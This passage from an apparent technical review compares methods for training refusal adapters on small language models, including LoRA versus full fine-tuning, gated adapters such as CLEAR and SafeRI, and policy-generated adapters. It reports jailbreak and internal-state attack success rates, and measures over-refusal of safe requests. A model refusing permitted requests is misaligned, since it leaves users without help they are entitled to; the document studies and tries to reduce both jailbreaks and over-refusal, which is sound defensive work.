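The developer also chooses which matrices to adapt. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. In Qwen and Llama models, the MLP block has three matrices, called the gate, up and down projections. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that adapting the MLP blocks alone worked about as well as adapting both kinds of block. Adapting only the up projections often worked as well and did better on two coding tests, while adapting only the down projections did worse. When they limited the up-projection adapter to 16 of the model's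 48 layers, the middle layers (17 to 32) nearly matched the full set, and early or late layers did worse. They did not test adapting attention alone, as Paramkusham did for task adapters.

If these findings hold at smaller sizes, the module could be a rank-1 adapter on every up projection of Llama 3.2 1B. This would have about 164,000 weights, compared with 3.4 million for the rank-16 attention adapter described earlier. *Safety for Whom?* used the training library's automatic selection of matrices, but listing them explicitly is safer because the defaults differ between model families.

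The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Mou and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. They found that full fine-tuning made models forget earlier abilities when the rate was too high, and that LoRA learned slowly when the rate was too low. In the table, higher rates go with fewer passes over the data. The best combination of rate and number of passes for a 1-billion-parameter model has to be found by testing.

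To save memory, the developer can load the frozen base model at 4 bits per weight and train the adapter at higher precision, a method called QLoRA. This reduces the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from about 14 GB to 3.5 GB, but saves less than 2 GB on Llama 3.2 1B. *SHARD* and Paramkusham's paper both used QLoRA for all their supervised adapter training, so neither shows whether the 4-bit base weakens refusal. The developer should test the finished adapter on the same quantized base that the phone will run, because rounding the weights changes the internal states the adapter acts on.

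A first run on a 1-billion-parameter model could use a rank of 16, an α of 32, a learning rate of 0.0001 and three passes over the training data, which is close to what *SHARD* and Paramkusham used. Adapting both the attention and MLP matrices avoids relying on findings about layers in a much larger model.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Mou and colleagues compared LoRA to full fine-tuning, and DPO to supervised training, on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Their safety data consisted of about 4,000 jailbreak prompts covering nine kinds of harm. GPT-4 had written a safe response to each prompt, which the dataset's creators checked with a classifier and corrected by hand. Each prompt also had an unsafe response, which DPO requires.

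They trained the full models either on safety data alone or on safety data mixed with 12,000 general examples, and the LoRA adapters on safety data alone. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The attack success rate (ASR) is measured on WildJailbreak, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. MT-Bench rates open-ended conversation out of 10, and MATH-500 contains competition math problems.

| Training | ASR, % | MT-Bench | MMLU, % | MATH-500, % |
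|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Supervised, full, safety data | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Supervised, full, mixed data | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| Supervised, LoRA, safety data | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| DPO, full, safety data | 15.95 | 7.64 | 69.98 | 66.4 |
| DPO, full, mixed data | 29.95 | 7.66 | 70.50 | 69.2 |
| DPO, LoRA, safety data | 29.40 | 7.71 | 70.20 | 71.6 |

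Supervised LoRA training gave the best compromise. It removed about four-fifths of the successful attacks and lowered the mathematics score by one point. Full supervised training on mixed data lowered it by almost ten points and left twice as many successful attacks. Adding more general examples to full fine-tuning preserved more ability but reduced the safety gain.

The LoRA results were similar on the other models, including a larger Qwen model from the paper's appendix:

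| Model | ASR: before | Supervised LoRA | DPO LoRA | MMLU: before | Supervised LoRA | DPO LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1 | 7.8 | 29.4 | 70.4 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 0.5 | 11.2 | 54.5 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.7 | 7.2 | 40.0 | 56.8 | 53.4 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.6 | 6.1 | 17.4 | 75.5 | 73.3 | 75.3 |

DPO preserved slightly more knowledge than supervised training but stopped far fewer attacks. The comparison may have been uneven, because in full fine-tuning the supervised runs made three passes over the data and the DPO runs made only one. Mou and colleagues also found that DPO changed the weights much less. The results favour trying supervised training first, but they do not show that DPO is inherently weaker.

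After full fine-tuning on safety data alone, Mistral scored 6% on MMLU and Llama scored 9%. Guessing on this four-choice test would give about 25%, so lost knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. A response counted as correct only if it began with the correct letter, so refusals and rambling answers were marked wrong. Full supervised training on mixed data raised Llama's score from 54% to 63%, which also suggests that the test partly measured answer format.

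The repeated-update test described earlier also favoured LoRA. On Qwen, full DPO ended with an ASR of 21.4%, compared with 14.6% for LoRA. On Llama, supervised LoRA training lowered the ASR from 18.3% to 10.8%, 5.8% and then 1.5%, and MMLU fell by less than one point. Full DPO ended at 8.7% and lost almost ten points of MMLU. But the staged LoRA runs ended with higher ASRs than the single runs on the whole dataset, which reached 7.8% on Qwen and 0.5% on Llama. Since an adapter takes little compute to train, a developer could retrain it from scratch on all the data after each round and compare it with the updated one.

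Mou and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, even though they describe WildJailbreak as including benign prompts. *C-ΔΘ* and *Safety for Whom?* showed that LoRA adapters trained only on refusals have over-refused badly. MMLU and MATH-500 would probably not reveal this problem, because few of their questions resemble disallowed requests. Mou and colleagues' results are good evidence that training on safety data alone can preserve a model's knowledge and mathematical ability, but not that a developer can leave permitted requests out of the training data.

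Its smallest model had 7 billion parameters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got a less encouraging result with a smaller model, Qwen2 1.5B, which they trained on refusals and tested on three language-understanding tasks. LoRA did not balance safety and ability well in this model, although it had done so in reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

They explain this with a simplified linear model of training. If refusal needs an update of rank r₀ and the adapter has a higher rank r, the damage to an existing ability is at most roughly

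C × (r − r₀)/d

where C is the loss from forgetting the ability completely and d measures how many directions in the weights the ability depends on. With r₀ = 1 and r = 8, the bound is 7% of C when d is 100 and 70% when d is 10. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that reasoning has a high d and simple instruction following a low one. However, Mou and colleagues preserved the abilities of ordinary instruction-tuned models, so the smaller size of the Qwen2 model may also have played a part.

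### Does safety occupy separate directions?

Mou and colleagues explain their results through the geometry of the weights. Any weight matrix W has a singular value decomposition, W = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the input space, ordered by how much W scales inputs along them. Suppose an ordinary prompt produces an input x along the main directions of a base matrix W₀. If the adapter's update ΔW acts only on directions perpendicular to those, then ΔWx is zero and the output is still W₀x. A jailbreak whose input has a component along the directions ΔW acts on would get a different output.

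When the first eight directions of each LoRA update were compared with the first eight of the matrix it modified, even the most similar pairs typically had a cosine similarity below 0.1. For full fine-tuning, the figure was generally above 0.4. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but it shifted the internal states less on benign prompts and more on jailbreaks. Adapters trained on finance or code overlapped more with Llama's main directions than the safety adapter did, and they reduced general ability more.

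A low-rank update can be almost orthogonal to the eight main directions by chance, so the low similarity doesn't show that the update learned anything special about safety. Llama 3.1 8B's internal states have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of only 0.016. The largest cosine across all the pairs and matrices would be roughly 0.06 by chance. The higher overlap for finance and code suggests a real difference between domains, but that comparison used only one model.

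Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the explanation more directly by trying to make updates more orthogonal to the base weights. Penalizing overlap during training had inconsistent effects. Removing the part of a trained update that overlapped with the base matrices' 64 main directions reduced safety, so they had to strengthen the remainder to restore it. The modified update did slightly better than ordinary LoRA on three reasoning and coding tests and slightly worse on a fourth. Orthogonality may therefore help a little, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason LoRA preserves ability.

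Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety has its own directions in a model's weights. They used five models, including three small ones (Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 3B). For each, they subtracted the pretrained weights from those of the released, safety-trained version and found the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained version on 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 unsafe responses, and kept only the part of the weight update that lay along those directions.

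The main directions strengthened both the unsafe update and the mathematics one, which suggests that they are not specific to safety. When the researchers kept a quarter of the directions on Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on the GSM8K arithmetic test was 21% with the main directions and 16–17% with random ones. Harmfulness, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 1 to 5, was 3.29 with the main directions and 3.05–3.11 with random ones. Removing the main directions from an update trained on both kinds of data reduced both mathematical ability and harmfulness.

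The researchers also found that the unsafe update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the update from the safety training it partly reversed. They got the same results on a version of Llama 3.2 1B that they had safety-trained with DPO, so the results do not depend on one training method.

The two papers could both be right, because Mou and colleagues compared a safety update with the base model's weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues mainly compared updates with each other. A refusal adapter could avoid the base model's strongest directions and still use the same directions as a mathematics adapter. Ponkshe and colleagues also used full fine-tuning, and the overlap could differ with LoRA. But only they tested 1-billion-parameter models, so a developer of a small model should measure ability after training instead of assuming that an update that avoids the base model's strongest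 directions will preserve it.

### Reasoning only about suspicious prompts

The training described so far teaches a model to refuse immediately. A model can also learn to reason about a request before deciding, which helps against jailbreaks but makes every answer longer. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to reason only about prompts that look like jailbreaks.

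The first phase teaches the small model the reasoning, using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model as the teacher. For each of 10,000 harmful prompts, the teacher receives the relevant safety policy and writes its reasoning and a final response. Llama Guard 3 filters out harmful responses, and the small model trains on the rest without the policy text. In trials with Qwen2.5 1.5B as the student, this teacher worked better than larger reasoning models and than ordinary models of 14 to 72 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues suspect that a small model can't easily reproduce the more complex reasoning of a very strong one. A 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak, even with its harmful responses removed.

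After this phase, the model reasons about almost everything, so the second phase teaches it when to respond without reasoning. The researchers ran the original small model on 10,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak's training set and picked 1,500 that it had answered unsafely. They trained the model to reason about these jailbreaks, and to respond directly to 1,000 plainly harmful prompts and 1,750 general tasks.

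The table compares EASE with plain refusal training and with deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons about safety before every response. WildChat contains malicious requests from real users, and HellaSwag tests everyday reasoning. The last two columns give the average number of tokens per response.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak ASR, % | WildChat ASR, % | GSM8K, % | Tokens, WildJailbreak | Tokens, HellaSwag |
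|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.8 | 32.2 | 63.8 | 666 | 29 |
| Refusal training | 23.3 | 17.3 | 63.0 | 310 | 30 |
| Deliberative alignment | 11.7 | 12.2 | 62.7 | 542 | 317 |
| EASE | 6.9 | 11.9 | 64.3 | 367 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.7 | 29.2 | 76.0 | 821 | 37 |
| Refusal training | 18.5 | 19.5 | 74.2 | 250 | 27 |
| Deliberative alignment | 11.2 | 13.0 | 75.2 | 559 | 331 |
| EASE | 5.4 | 12.2 | 75.6 | 343 | 35 |
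| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 40.3 | 70.2 | 493 | 27 |
| Refusal training | 12.7 | 26.1 | 66.2 | 61 | 29 |
| Deliberative alignment | 11.1 | 21.9 | 69.9 | 647 | 340 |
| EASE | 3.4 | 8.4 | 69.8 | 333 | 33 |

On a phone generating 20 tokens a second, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would take 16 seconds to generate an average HellaSwag response with deliberative alignment and under two seconds with EASE. The models trained with EASE used reasoning on 78% to 81% of the WildJailbreak prompts, at most 4.5% of plain harmful requests and none of the general tasks. They still generated more tokens on jailbreaks than the refusal-trained models did, so the extra safety makes responses to jailbreaks slower.

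Choosing the second-phase prompts carefully also mattered. With randomly selected jailbreaks, the ASR of the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 10.2% instead of 6.9%. Without the second phase, the ASR was 6.5%, but HellaSwag responses averaged 272 tokens.

WildJailbreak supplied both training and test prompts, so the results on other tests are more informative. On WildChat, EASE was clearly better than refusal training on all three models, but only slightly better than deliberative alignment on the two Qwen models. Against three other jailbreak methods, the original models had ASRs of 12% to 44%, while the EASE versions had ASRs of 0% to 6%.

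Plain refusal training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by less than one point, but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's by four points. The loss in ability evidently depends on more than model size. Shi and colleagues do not mention LoRA, so these figures don't show how much training an adapter would reduce ability or whether an adapter could learn the selective reasoning.

They also did not test benign look-alikes, which are harmless requests with alarming wording. The general tasks taught the models to answer ordinary prompts directly, but a look-alike could still trigger the reasoning and end in a refusal. A developer adapting the method could add look-alikes with direct answers to the second phase, then measure how often the model refuses them and how often it reasons about them first.

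## Switching the module on only for risky requests

An always-on refusal adapter changes the model's calculations for every request. It adds an update to the output of each adapted matrix, whether a customer asks which fund to buy or how to reset a password. Including permitted requests in the training data can keep the effect on ordinary answers small, but no training set covers everything users will ask.

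A gate avoids the problem by adjusting the adapter's strength for each request. The gate is a small network that estimates how risky a request is from the base model's internal states. When it sets the strength to zero, the base model gives the same answer it would have given without the module.

### How CLEAR sets the adapter's strength

*CLEAR* handles each request in four steps:

1. The base model processes the prompt with the adapter off.
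2. The gate takes the internal states of the prompt's tokens at three middle and later layers and pools them into one vector.
3. A two-layer network turns this vector into a score g between 0 and 1.
4. The model processes the prompt again and writes its answer with the adapter at strength g.

In the last step, each adapted matrix W turns its input h into

h′ = (W + gΔW)h

where ΔW is the adapter's usual update, (α/r)BA. At g = 0.5, for example, the model adds half of the update. Every layer uses the same g, and the score stays fixed until the answer is finished.

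The gate is small. Gemma 2 2B represents each token as 2,304 numbers, and the gate's hidden layer is one-eighth as wide, at 288. Counting weights and biases, the gate has

(2304 × 288 + 288) + (288 × 1 + 1) = 664,129

parameters. The adapter has rank 8 and covers only the query and value projections, which adds another 1.6 million. The same design on Llama 3.2 1B would have about 1.4 million parameters in total and take up less than 3 MB.

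The second pass over the prompt is a larger overhead than the storage, adding about as much computation as a LoRA detector. Unlike a probe that switches an adapter on or off, CLEAR needs this pass even for harmless requests, because a continuous score is rarely exactly zero. A developer could round low scores down to zero and have the model continue from the first pass, but that would change the method and need its own tests.

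### Training the gate and the adapter together

The training data came from WildJailbreak and contained 132,778 harmful prompts and 128,781 benign ones. Both groups include plain and adversarial prompts. The adversarial prompts in the harmful group are jailbreaks, while those in the benign group only look like jailbreaks.

Two losses train the gate. The first is the usual classification loss, which pushes g towards 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for benign ones, with extra weight on the adversarial prompts. The second compares each harmful prompt u in a batch with each benign prompt s:

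L(u, s) = max(0, m − (g_u − g_s))

This loss is zero only if the harmful prompt scores higher than the benign one by at least the margin m, which was 0.7 in one of the Gemma runs. Pairs get the most weight when the gap is smallest or the benign prompt scores higher.

The second loss is useful because g controls how much of the adapter is added. If a harmful prompt scores 0.55 and a benign one 0.45, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would label both correctly, but the adapter would act at about half strength on both. With a margin of 0.7, this pair has a loss of 0.6, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, the model whose gate was trained only with an ordinary classification loss had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.25% on HarmBench and refused 14.4% of safe XSTest prompts. With the full set of losses, these rates were 0% and 9.6%.

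The adapter is trained only on harmful prompts and their safe responses, with a penalty on the size of ΔW. Adapters trained this way have over-refused badly when always on, so CLEAR relies on its gate to keep permitted requests from being refused. If the gate opens by mistake for a permitted request, it applies an adapter that was never trained to answer such requests. The adapter also acts at strength g during training, so it learns little from harmful prompts with low scores.

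Training both parts on Gemma took 3 hours 55 minutes on one data-center graphics card. The always-on adapter took 1 hour 48 minutes.

### CLEAR against always-on training

The researchers compared CLEAR with full fine-tuning and with an always-on LoRA adapter that had the same rank and position. All three used the same WildJailbreak data. These are the median results of three runs, in percent:

| Model and training | HarmBench ASR | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
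|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.5 | 48.5 | 4.8 | 46.5 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0 | 90.0 | 5.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 | 48.0 |
| Always-on LoRA | 1.0 | 88.5 | 4.4 | 38.2 | 54.5 | 47.2 |
| CLEAR | 0.0 | 96.0 | 9.6 | 41.6 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.3 | 88.5 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 66.8 | 52.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0 | 94.0 | 10.8 | 66.3 | 63.9 | 48.3 |
| Always-on LoRA | 0.0 | 82.5 | 6.4 | 66.7 | 64.2 | 50.5 |
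| CLEAR | 0.5 | 92.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 | 52.6 |

All three methods nearly eliminated successful HarmBench attacks, so the methods differ mainly in their effects on ability and over-refusal. The always-on adapter lowered the GSM8K arithmetic score by about 8 points on both models. CLEAR avoided most of that loss on Llama but less than half of it on Gemma.

When the gate is closed, the model gives the same answers as the base model, so CLEAR's losses on GSM8K and MMLU mean that the gate was partly open on ordinary arithmetic and knowledge questions. On Llama, its MMLU score was the lowest of the four. The gate may have opened because these prompts were unlike its training data, since the benign training prompts all came from WildJailbreak and the GSM8K test puts five worked examples before each question. Adding examples of the deployer's own ordinary traffic to the gate's training data seems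 a sensible precaution.

CLEAR doubled Gemma's over-refusal rate from 4.8% to 9.6%, while the rate with the always-on adapter was 4.4%. One likely reason is that the always-on adapter was also trained on benign prompts. In a separate comparison of gate designs, a gate that appears to have the same configuration led to refusals on 14.4% of the safe prompts, so CLEAR's true over-refusal rate is uncertain.

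The refusal rates also depend on wording, because the XSTest score counts a response as a refusal only if it begins with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Before training, Gemma refused 48.5% of unsafe prompts by this rule, even though it answered only 9.5% of the HarmBench requests. Some of the rise to 96% may come from a change in how the model words its refusals.

The gate's design also affected the GSM8K score. A gate that read only layer 16 of Gemma gave a score of 34.4%, lower than the always-on adapter's, so a badly trained gate can evidently be worse for ordinary requests than no gate. Reading layers 12, 16 and 20 raised the score to 41.9%.

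### Why the always-on adapter lost so much

These losses are hard to reconcile with the results of Mou and colleagues, whose always-on adapters lowered MATH-500 scores by one point on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.2 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's small size can't be the main explanation, since Llama 3 8B lost just as much in the CLEAR experiment. The rank and the multiplier can't be the main explanation either, because both groups appear to have used a rank of 8 and an α of 16.

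The amount of training differed far more:

| Setting | Mou and colleagues | Always-on LoRA in *CLEAR* |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | About 4,000 | 261,559 |
| Benign examples included | No | Yes, about half |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| Mathematics test | MATH-500 | GSM8K, with five worked examples |

The second adapter was trained on 65 times as many examples at a learning rate 30 times higher, so it had much more opportunity to drift from the base model. The benign half of the data could have added to the drift, because the adapter learned to imitate the dataset's answers to ordinary prompts as well as its refusals. The test may also exaggerate the loss, because it scores GSM8K by exact match. An adapter that changes how the model presents its final answer can lower the score without making its arithmetic worse.

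Nobody has separated these causes. Training an always-on adapter for Gemma 2 2B on 4,000 examples at the lower learning rate, then running the same GSM8K test, would largely separate them. Until someone does this, a developer who sees a large loss of ability should try a lower learning rate and less data before adding a gate.

### What happens on smaller models

The researchers also applied CLEAR to four Qwen2.5 models. ROC-AUC measures how well the gate ranks harmful prompts above safe ones. The last column gives the difference between the gate's average scores for the two groups.

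| Model | HarmBench ASR, % | GSM8K, % | MMLU, % | Gate ROC-AUC | Difference in average g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 22.5 → 0.25 | 31.5 → 32.6 | 46.9 → 45.8 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.25 → 0.25 | 51.4 → 51.7 | 60.3 → 60.0 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.5 → 0.25 | 63.2 → 62.9 | 66.4 → 66.4 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.0 → 2.0 | 82.2 → 82.2 | 74.2 → 74.2 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

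The gate distinguished harmful prompts from safe ones better in larger models. At 0.5 billion parameters, a randomly chosen safe prompt scored higher than a harmful one about 22% of the time. Yet the module worked well on HarmBench at every size and hardly affected GSM8K scores.

It is doubtful that the gate preserved arithmetic performance. On the three smaller models, its average scores for harmful and safe prompts differed by less than 0.1, so the adapter acted at similar strengths on both groups. The gate may still have protected arithmetic if arithmetic questions scored much lower than these safe prompts. Alternatively, refusal training may do little damage to arithmetic in Qwen models, as Mou and colleagues found for Qwen2.5 7B without a gate. An always-on adapter trained on the same Qwen models would show which explanation is right, but the comparison includes only the base models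 and CLEAR.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model refused 48.8% of safe XSTest prompts before CLEAR and 48.0% after. Over-refusal rose from 16.4% to 20.8% at 3 billion parameters and from 4.0% to 6.4% at 7 billion. A gate leaves the base model's behavior unchanged when the module is off, so it can't fix a base model that refuses too much. Fixing that requires an adapter trained to answer safe requests that resemble harmful ones, and a gate that switches the adapter on for those requests.

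### Mixing output scores instead of weights

Krishna and colleagues avoid the second pass with an adapter that, like their detectors, reads the base model's internal states without altering them. It produces its own scores for the next token, which the app mixes with the base model's:

p = softmax(λz_base + (1 − λ)z_adapter)

z_base and z_adapter are the token scores from the base model and the adapter. At λ = 1 only the base model's scores determine the tokens, and at λ = 0 only the adapter's do. The app can change λ without retraining. Mixing the scores of a base model and a LoRA-trained version also works, but requires running both models.

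The researchers built two main versions. One is a side network like the one in their detector experiment. It adds less than 1% to the computation, but it wrote poor text when its scores weren't mixed with the base model's. The other is a copy of the base model's last two layers with a LoRA adapter trained on it. The earlier layers run once and feed both the original last two layers and the copies. This adds about 6% to the computation on a 7-billion-parameter model. On Llama 3.2 1B, which has only 16 layers, it would add about 10%.

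The base model was Zephyr 7B, which has had no explicit safety training. The researchers trained each adapter with direct preference optimization on HH-RLHF and compared it with an ordinary LoRA adapter trained the same way. In the switched versions, a detector trained on AEGIS2.0 classifies the prompt and sets λ to 1 if it is safe or 0 if it is unsafe.

| Version of Zephyr 7B | MT-Bench, out of 10 | MMLU, % | StrongReject score, lower is safer | Safe responses on JailbreakBench, % |
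|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15 |
| Always-on LoRA | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Duplicated layers, switched | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55 |
| Side network, switched | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74 |

Switching the duplicated layers on only for risky requests preserved more of the model's ability than leaving them always on. The model kept its full MT-Bench score for conversation with the switch, compared with 92% without it. However, switching made the model slightly less safe. The layers reduced the StrongReject score by 81% with the switch, compared with 86% without it, probably because the detector missed some unsafe prompts.

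The side network has the best safety score in the table, possibly in part because StrongReject gives low scores to unhelpful responses, including incoherent ones. This network's text deteriorated quickly as λ approached zero, and the switch sets λ to exactly zero on flagged prompts. Its lower MMLU score fits this explanation. Both switched versions use the same detector and should flag the same questions, so the side network evidently did more damage to the answers to questions flagged by mistake.

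For a small model, the duplicated layers are the more attractive design because they start as exact copies of working layers and don't need the day of pretraining on eight data-center graphics cards that the side network needed. But Krishna and colleagues tested these adapters only on a 7-billion-parameter model, and none of the four benchmarks measures how often the model refuses harmless requests that resemble risky ones. The always-on adapter was also heavily trained, with ten passes over the preference data, so the gap might be smaller against an adapter with less training.

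### When the gate is wrong

A disallowed request that the gate misses gets only the base model's own refusal training. For a gate that is either on or off, the overall attack success rate is

ASR = ca + (1 − c)b

where c is the share of disallowed requests that the gate catches, a is the ASR with the adapter on, and b is the base model's ASR on the requests the gate misses. Suppose the gate catches 90% and the adapter refuses all but 1% of those. If the base model answers 40% of the missed requests, the overall ASR is 4.9%. For the bank's rule against recommending products, the base model has no refusal training to fall back on, so b is close to 1 and the ASR is about 11%. A gate is therefore riskier for a business rule than for general harms, and an always-on adapter may be the better choice if it does little damage to ordinary answers.

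One remedy is to keep the adapter slightly active at all times. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) adds a constant ε, called a safety floor, to the gate's score:

y = W₀x + (g + ε) × LoRA(x)

With ε = 0.1, missed prompts and harmless ones both still get a tenth of the adapter's update. This floor brings back a weaker form of the always-on problem, and a tenth of the update may be too little to produce a refusal. In this design, the gate reads one layer, and the adapter acts only from a chosen layer onwards. If the gate's layer comes before the adapter's first layer, the model can compute the score partway through processing the prompt and continue without a second pass. CLEAR could use the same arrangement, but its early layers would then be unadapted.

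CLEAR also computes its score from the prompt alone, before the answer begins, so it can't switch the module on partway through if an allowed request leads to a disallowed answer. The bank's customer might ask for a neutral comparison of two funds, which the bank allows, and the model might end the comparison by recommending one.

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) updates the gate at every token instead. The method is for vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and was tested on models with 2 to 11 billion parameters. At each step, a linear classifier takes the last layer's state and estimates whether the answer is about to become unsafe. If the estimate passes a threshold, the adapter switches on for the next K tokens, and each new crossing restarts the count. With K = 8, a crossing at token 10 switches the adapter on for tokens 11 to 18. On a model as wide as Llama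 3.2 1B, the classifier would need only 4,098 weights.

The adapter needs different training data here because it has to redirect an answer that has already begun. Each example contains the start of an unsafe answer, cut off just before the first clearly risky token, then a transition such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. The adapter trains only on the transition and the continuation. The classifier trains separately to recognize the cut-off point. Where the developer puts that point is partly a matter of judgment, because the adapter interrupts harmless answers if the point is too early, and unsafe text appears before the adapter switches on if it is too late.

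Ma and colleagues report that the method reduces the remaining unsafe responses while preserving general ability. The adapter acts one token after a risk is detected, and it can't withdraw text the customer has already seen. It also can't affect the first token, which strongly influences whether a model refuses. A developer could use a prompt gate for openly disallowed requests and a token gate for answers that drift into disallowed content.

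*CLEAR* also tested attacks that alter the model's internal states, by adding small changes at three depths in Gemma 2 2B. The attack success rates were 0%, 7.1% and 18.4% for CLEAR, compared with 54%, 48% and 31% for the always-on adapter. However, CLEAR had a second defence that pulled internal states back towards those of benign prompts, more strongly when the gate's score was high, so the result doesn't show that the gate alone resists tampering.

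### Choosing an adapter by policy

A gate adjusts one adapter to each request. Compliance2LoRA, built by Pathmanathan and Huang, instead produces an adapter for each set of policies. It is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network.

A frozen embedding model turns each policy's text into a vector. Attention layers combine the vectors of the policies that apply and mask out the rest. A final network turns the result into a rank-32 adapter for all seven types of matrix in the attention and MLP blocks. Every layer of the language model uses the same adapter weights, so the hypernetwork produces far fewer numbers. The hypernetwork has to run only when a user's policies change, so a deployer could run it on a server and send the finished adapter to the phone.

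To create the training data, the researchers had the language model answer each harmful prompt four times: with all the policies in its instructions, with all but the relevant one, with only the relevant one, and with none. The hypernetwork first learns to generate adapters that make the model give the same responses without the policy text. Preference training then uses pairs of these responses, reversing which one is preferred when the relevant policy is switched off. For a request about someone's personal data, the response that includes reasoning about privacy is preferred when the privacy policy is on and rejected when it is off.

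With all policies on, the adapters generated by Compliance2LoRA did slightly better than the alternatives. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they gave safe responses to 90.1% of harmful test prompts, compared with 87.5% for writing the policies into the prompt and 84.5% for training a separate model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 97.6%, 93.6% and 97.0%, respectively.

The harder test is switching off two policies at once, which the training data had no dedicated examples of. GPT-4o counted how many of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses reasoned explicitly about each of three policies, before and after the switch:

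| Policies switched off | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and privacy | 173 → 56 | 170 → 82 | 109 → 94 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 173 → 66 | 170 → 189 | 109 → 63 |
| Privacy and sexual content | 173 → 138 | 170 → 74 | 109 → 58 |

The switches mostly affected the intended policies, but between a third and a little over half of the mentions remained after a policy was switched off. In the last row, the misinformation count fell by 20% although that policy was still on. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the same switch raised the misinformation count by 35%.

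These tests used new combinations of policies from the hypernetwork's training data, so they don't show whether it could produce a working adapter for an entirely new policy. The bank would probably have to include its investment rule in the training data. The generated adapter is also active on every request from the user it was made for. Pathmanathan and Huang measured safety and reasoning about policies, but neither measure shows over-refusal or damage to ordinary answers. In principle, a deployer could add a gate to the generated adapter, but the gate would have to recognize which requests each user's policies disallow.

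## Combining the refusal adapter with a task adapter

A small model often needs a task adapter as well as a refusal adapter. The bank, for example, might train a task adapter on thousands of answered questions about its accounts and loans. Task training can weaken refusal, and the refusal adapter can make the model worse at its task, so the developer has to test the two together.

### Three ways to combine them

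The developer can train the adapters one after the other, mix safety examples into the task data, or train the adapters separately and add their updates.

When the refusal adapter comes second, it trains with the finished task adapter switched on and frozen, so it learns to correct the model that customers will use. But every new task adapter then needs its own refusal adapter. Xue and Mirzasoleiman chose this order for reasoning models because learning to reason takes long training and large weight changes, which often undo earlier safety training. At 7 to 14 billion parameters, a refusal adapter trained afterwards left reasoning scores close to their previous level. It slightly lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's coding scores and the 8-billion-parameter model's competition mathematics score, and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's scores. They had less success with an ordinary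 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Mixing safety examples into the task data produces a single adapter that learns both the task and the refusals. Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, tested Bianchi and colleagues' recipe this way, with 1,000 task examples. After training on arithmetic problems alone, Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses to 33.0% of test prompts, as judged by a classifier. Adding safety examples reduced this to 7.9%, left arithmetic accuracy almost unchanged (70.6% against 70.4%) and lengthened training by about 7%.

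Mixing in safety examples worked less well when the task data contained harmful answers. When a tenth of the task examples had harmful answers, mixing cut harmful responses from 75.2% to 19.6% on Llama 3 8B and from 72.2% to 27.3% on Qwen3 4B. When half of them did, the rate on Llama 3 8B fell only from 80.7% to 66.3%. Task data should therefore be screened for harmful answers before safety examples are added.

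When Mou and colleagues fully fine-tuned models on mixed data, adding more general examples reduced the gain in safety, and the source of those examples also affected the result. A large task dataset could similarly weaken refusals.

Adding separately trained updates avoids this balancing and takes fewer training runs. A developer with five tasks and three policies needs eight runs, compared with fifteen for mixing and twenty for training one after the other. But the two adapters are never trained together, so nothing in training prevents them from interfering with each other.

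### The correct merge

Let the subscript d stand for the task (or domain) adapter and s for the safety adapter. Each has its own multiplier, s_d or s_s, equal to its α/r. The merged update for one weight matrix is

ΔW = s_d B_d A_d + λ s_s B_s A_s

The task adapter acts at full strength, and λ sets the strength of the safety adapter.

The developer can add ΔW to the base weights, or keep it as one detachable adapter by stacking the factors. The rows of A_s go below the rows of A_d, and the columns of B_s go to the right of the columns of B_d:

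A_m = [A_d; A_s]

B_m = [s_d B_d, λ s_s B_s]

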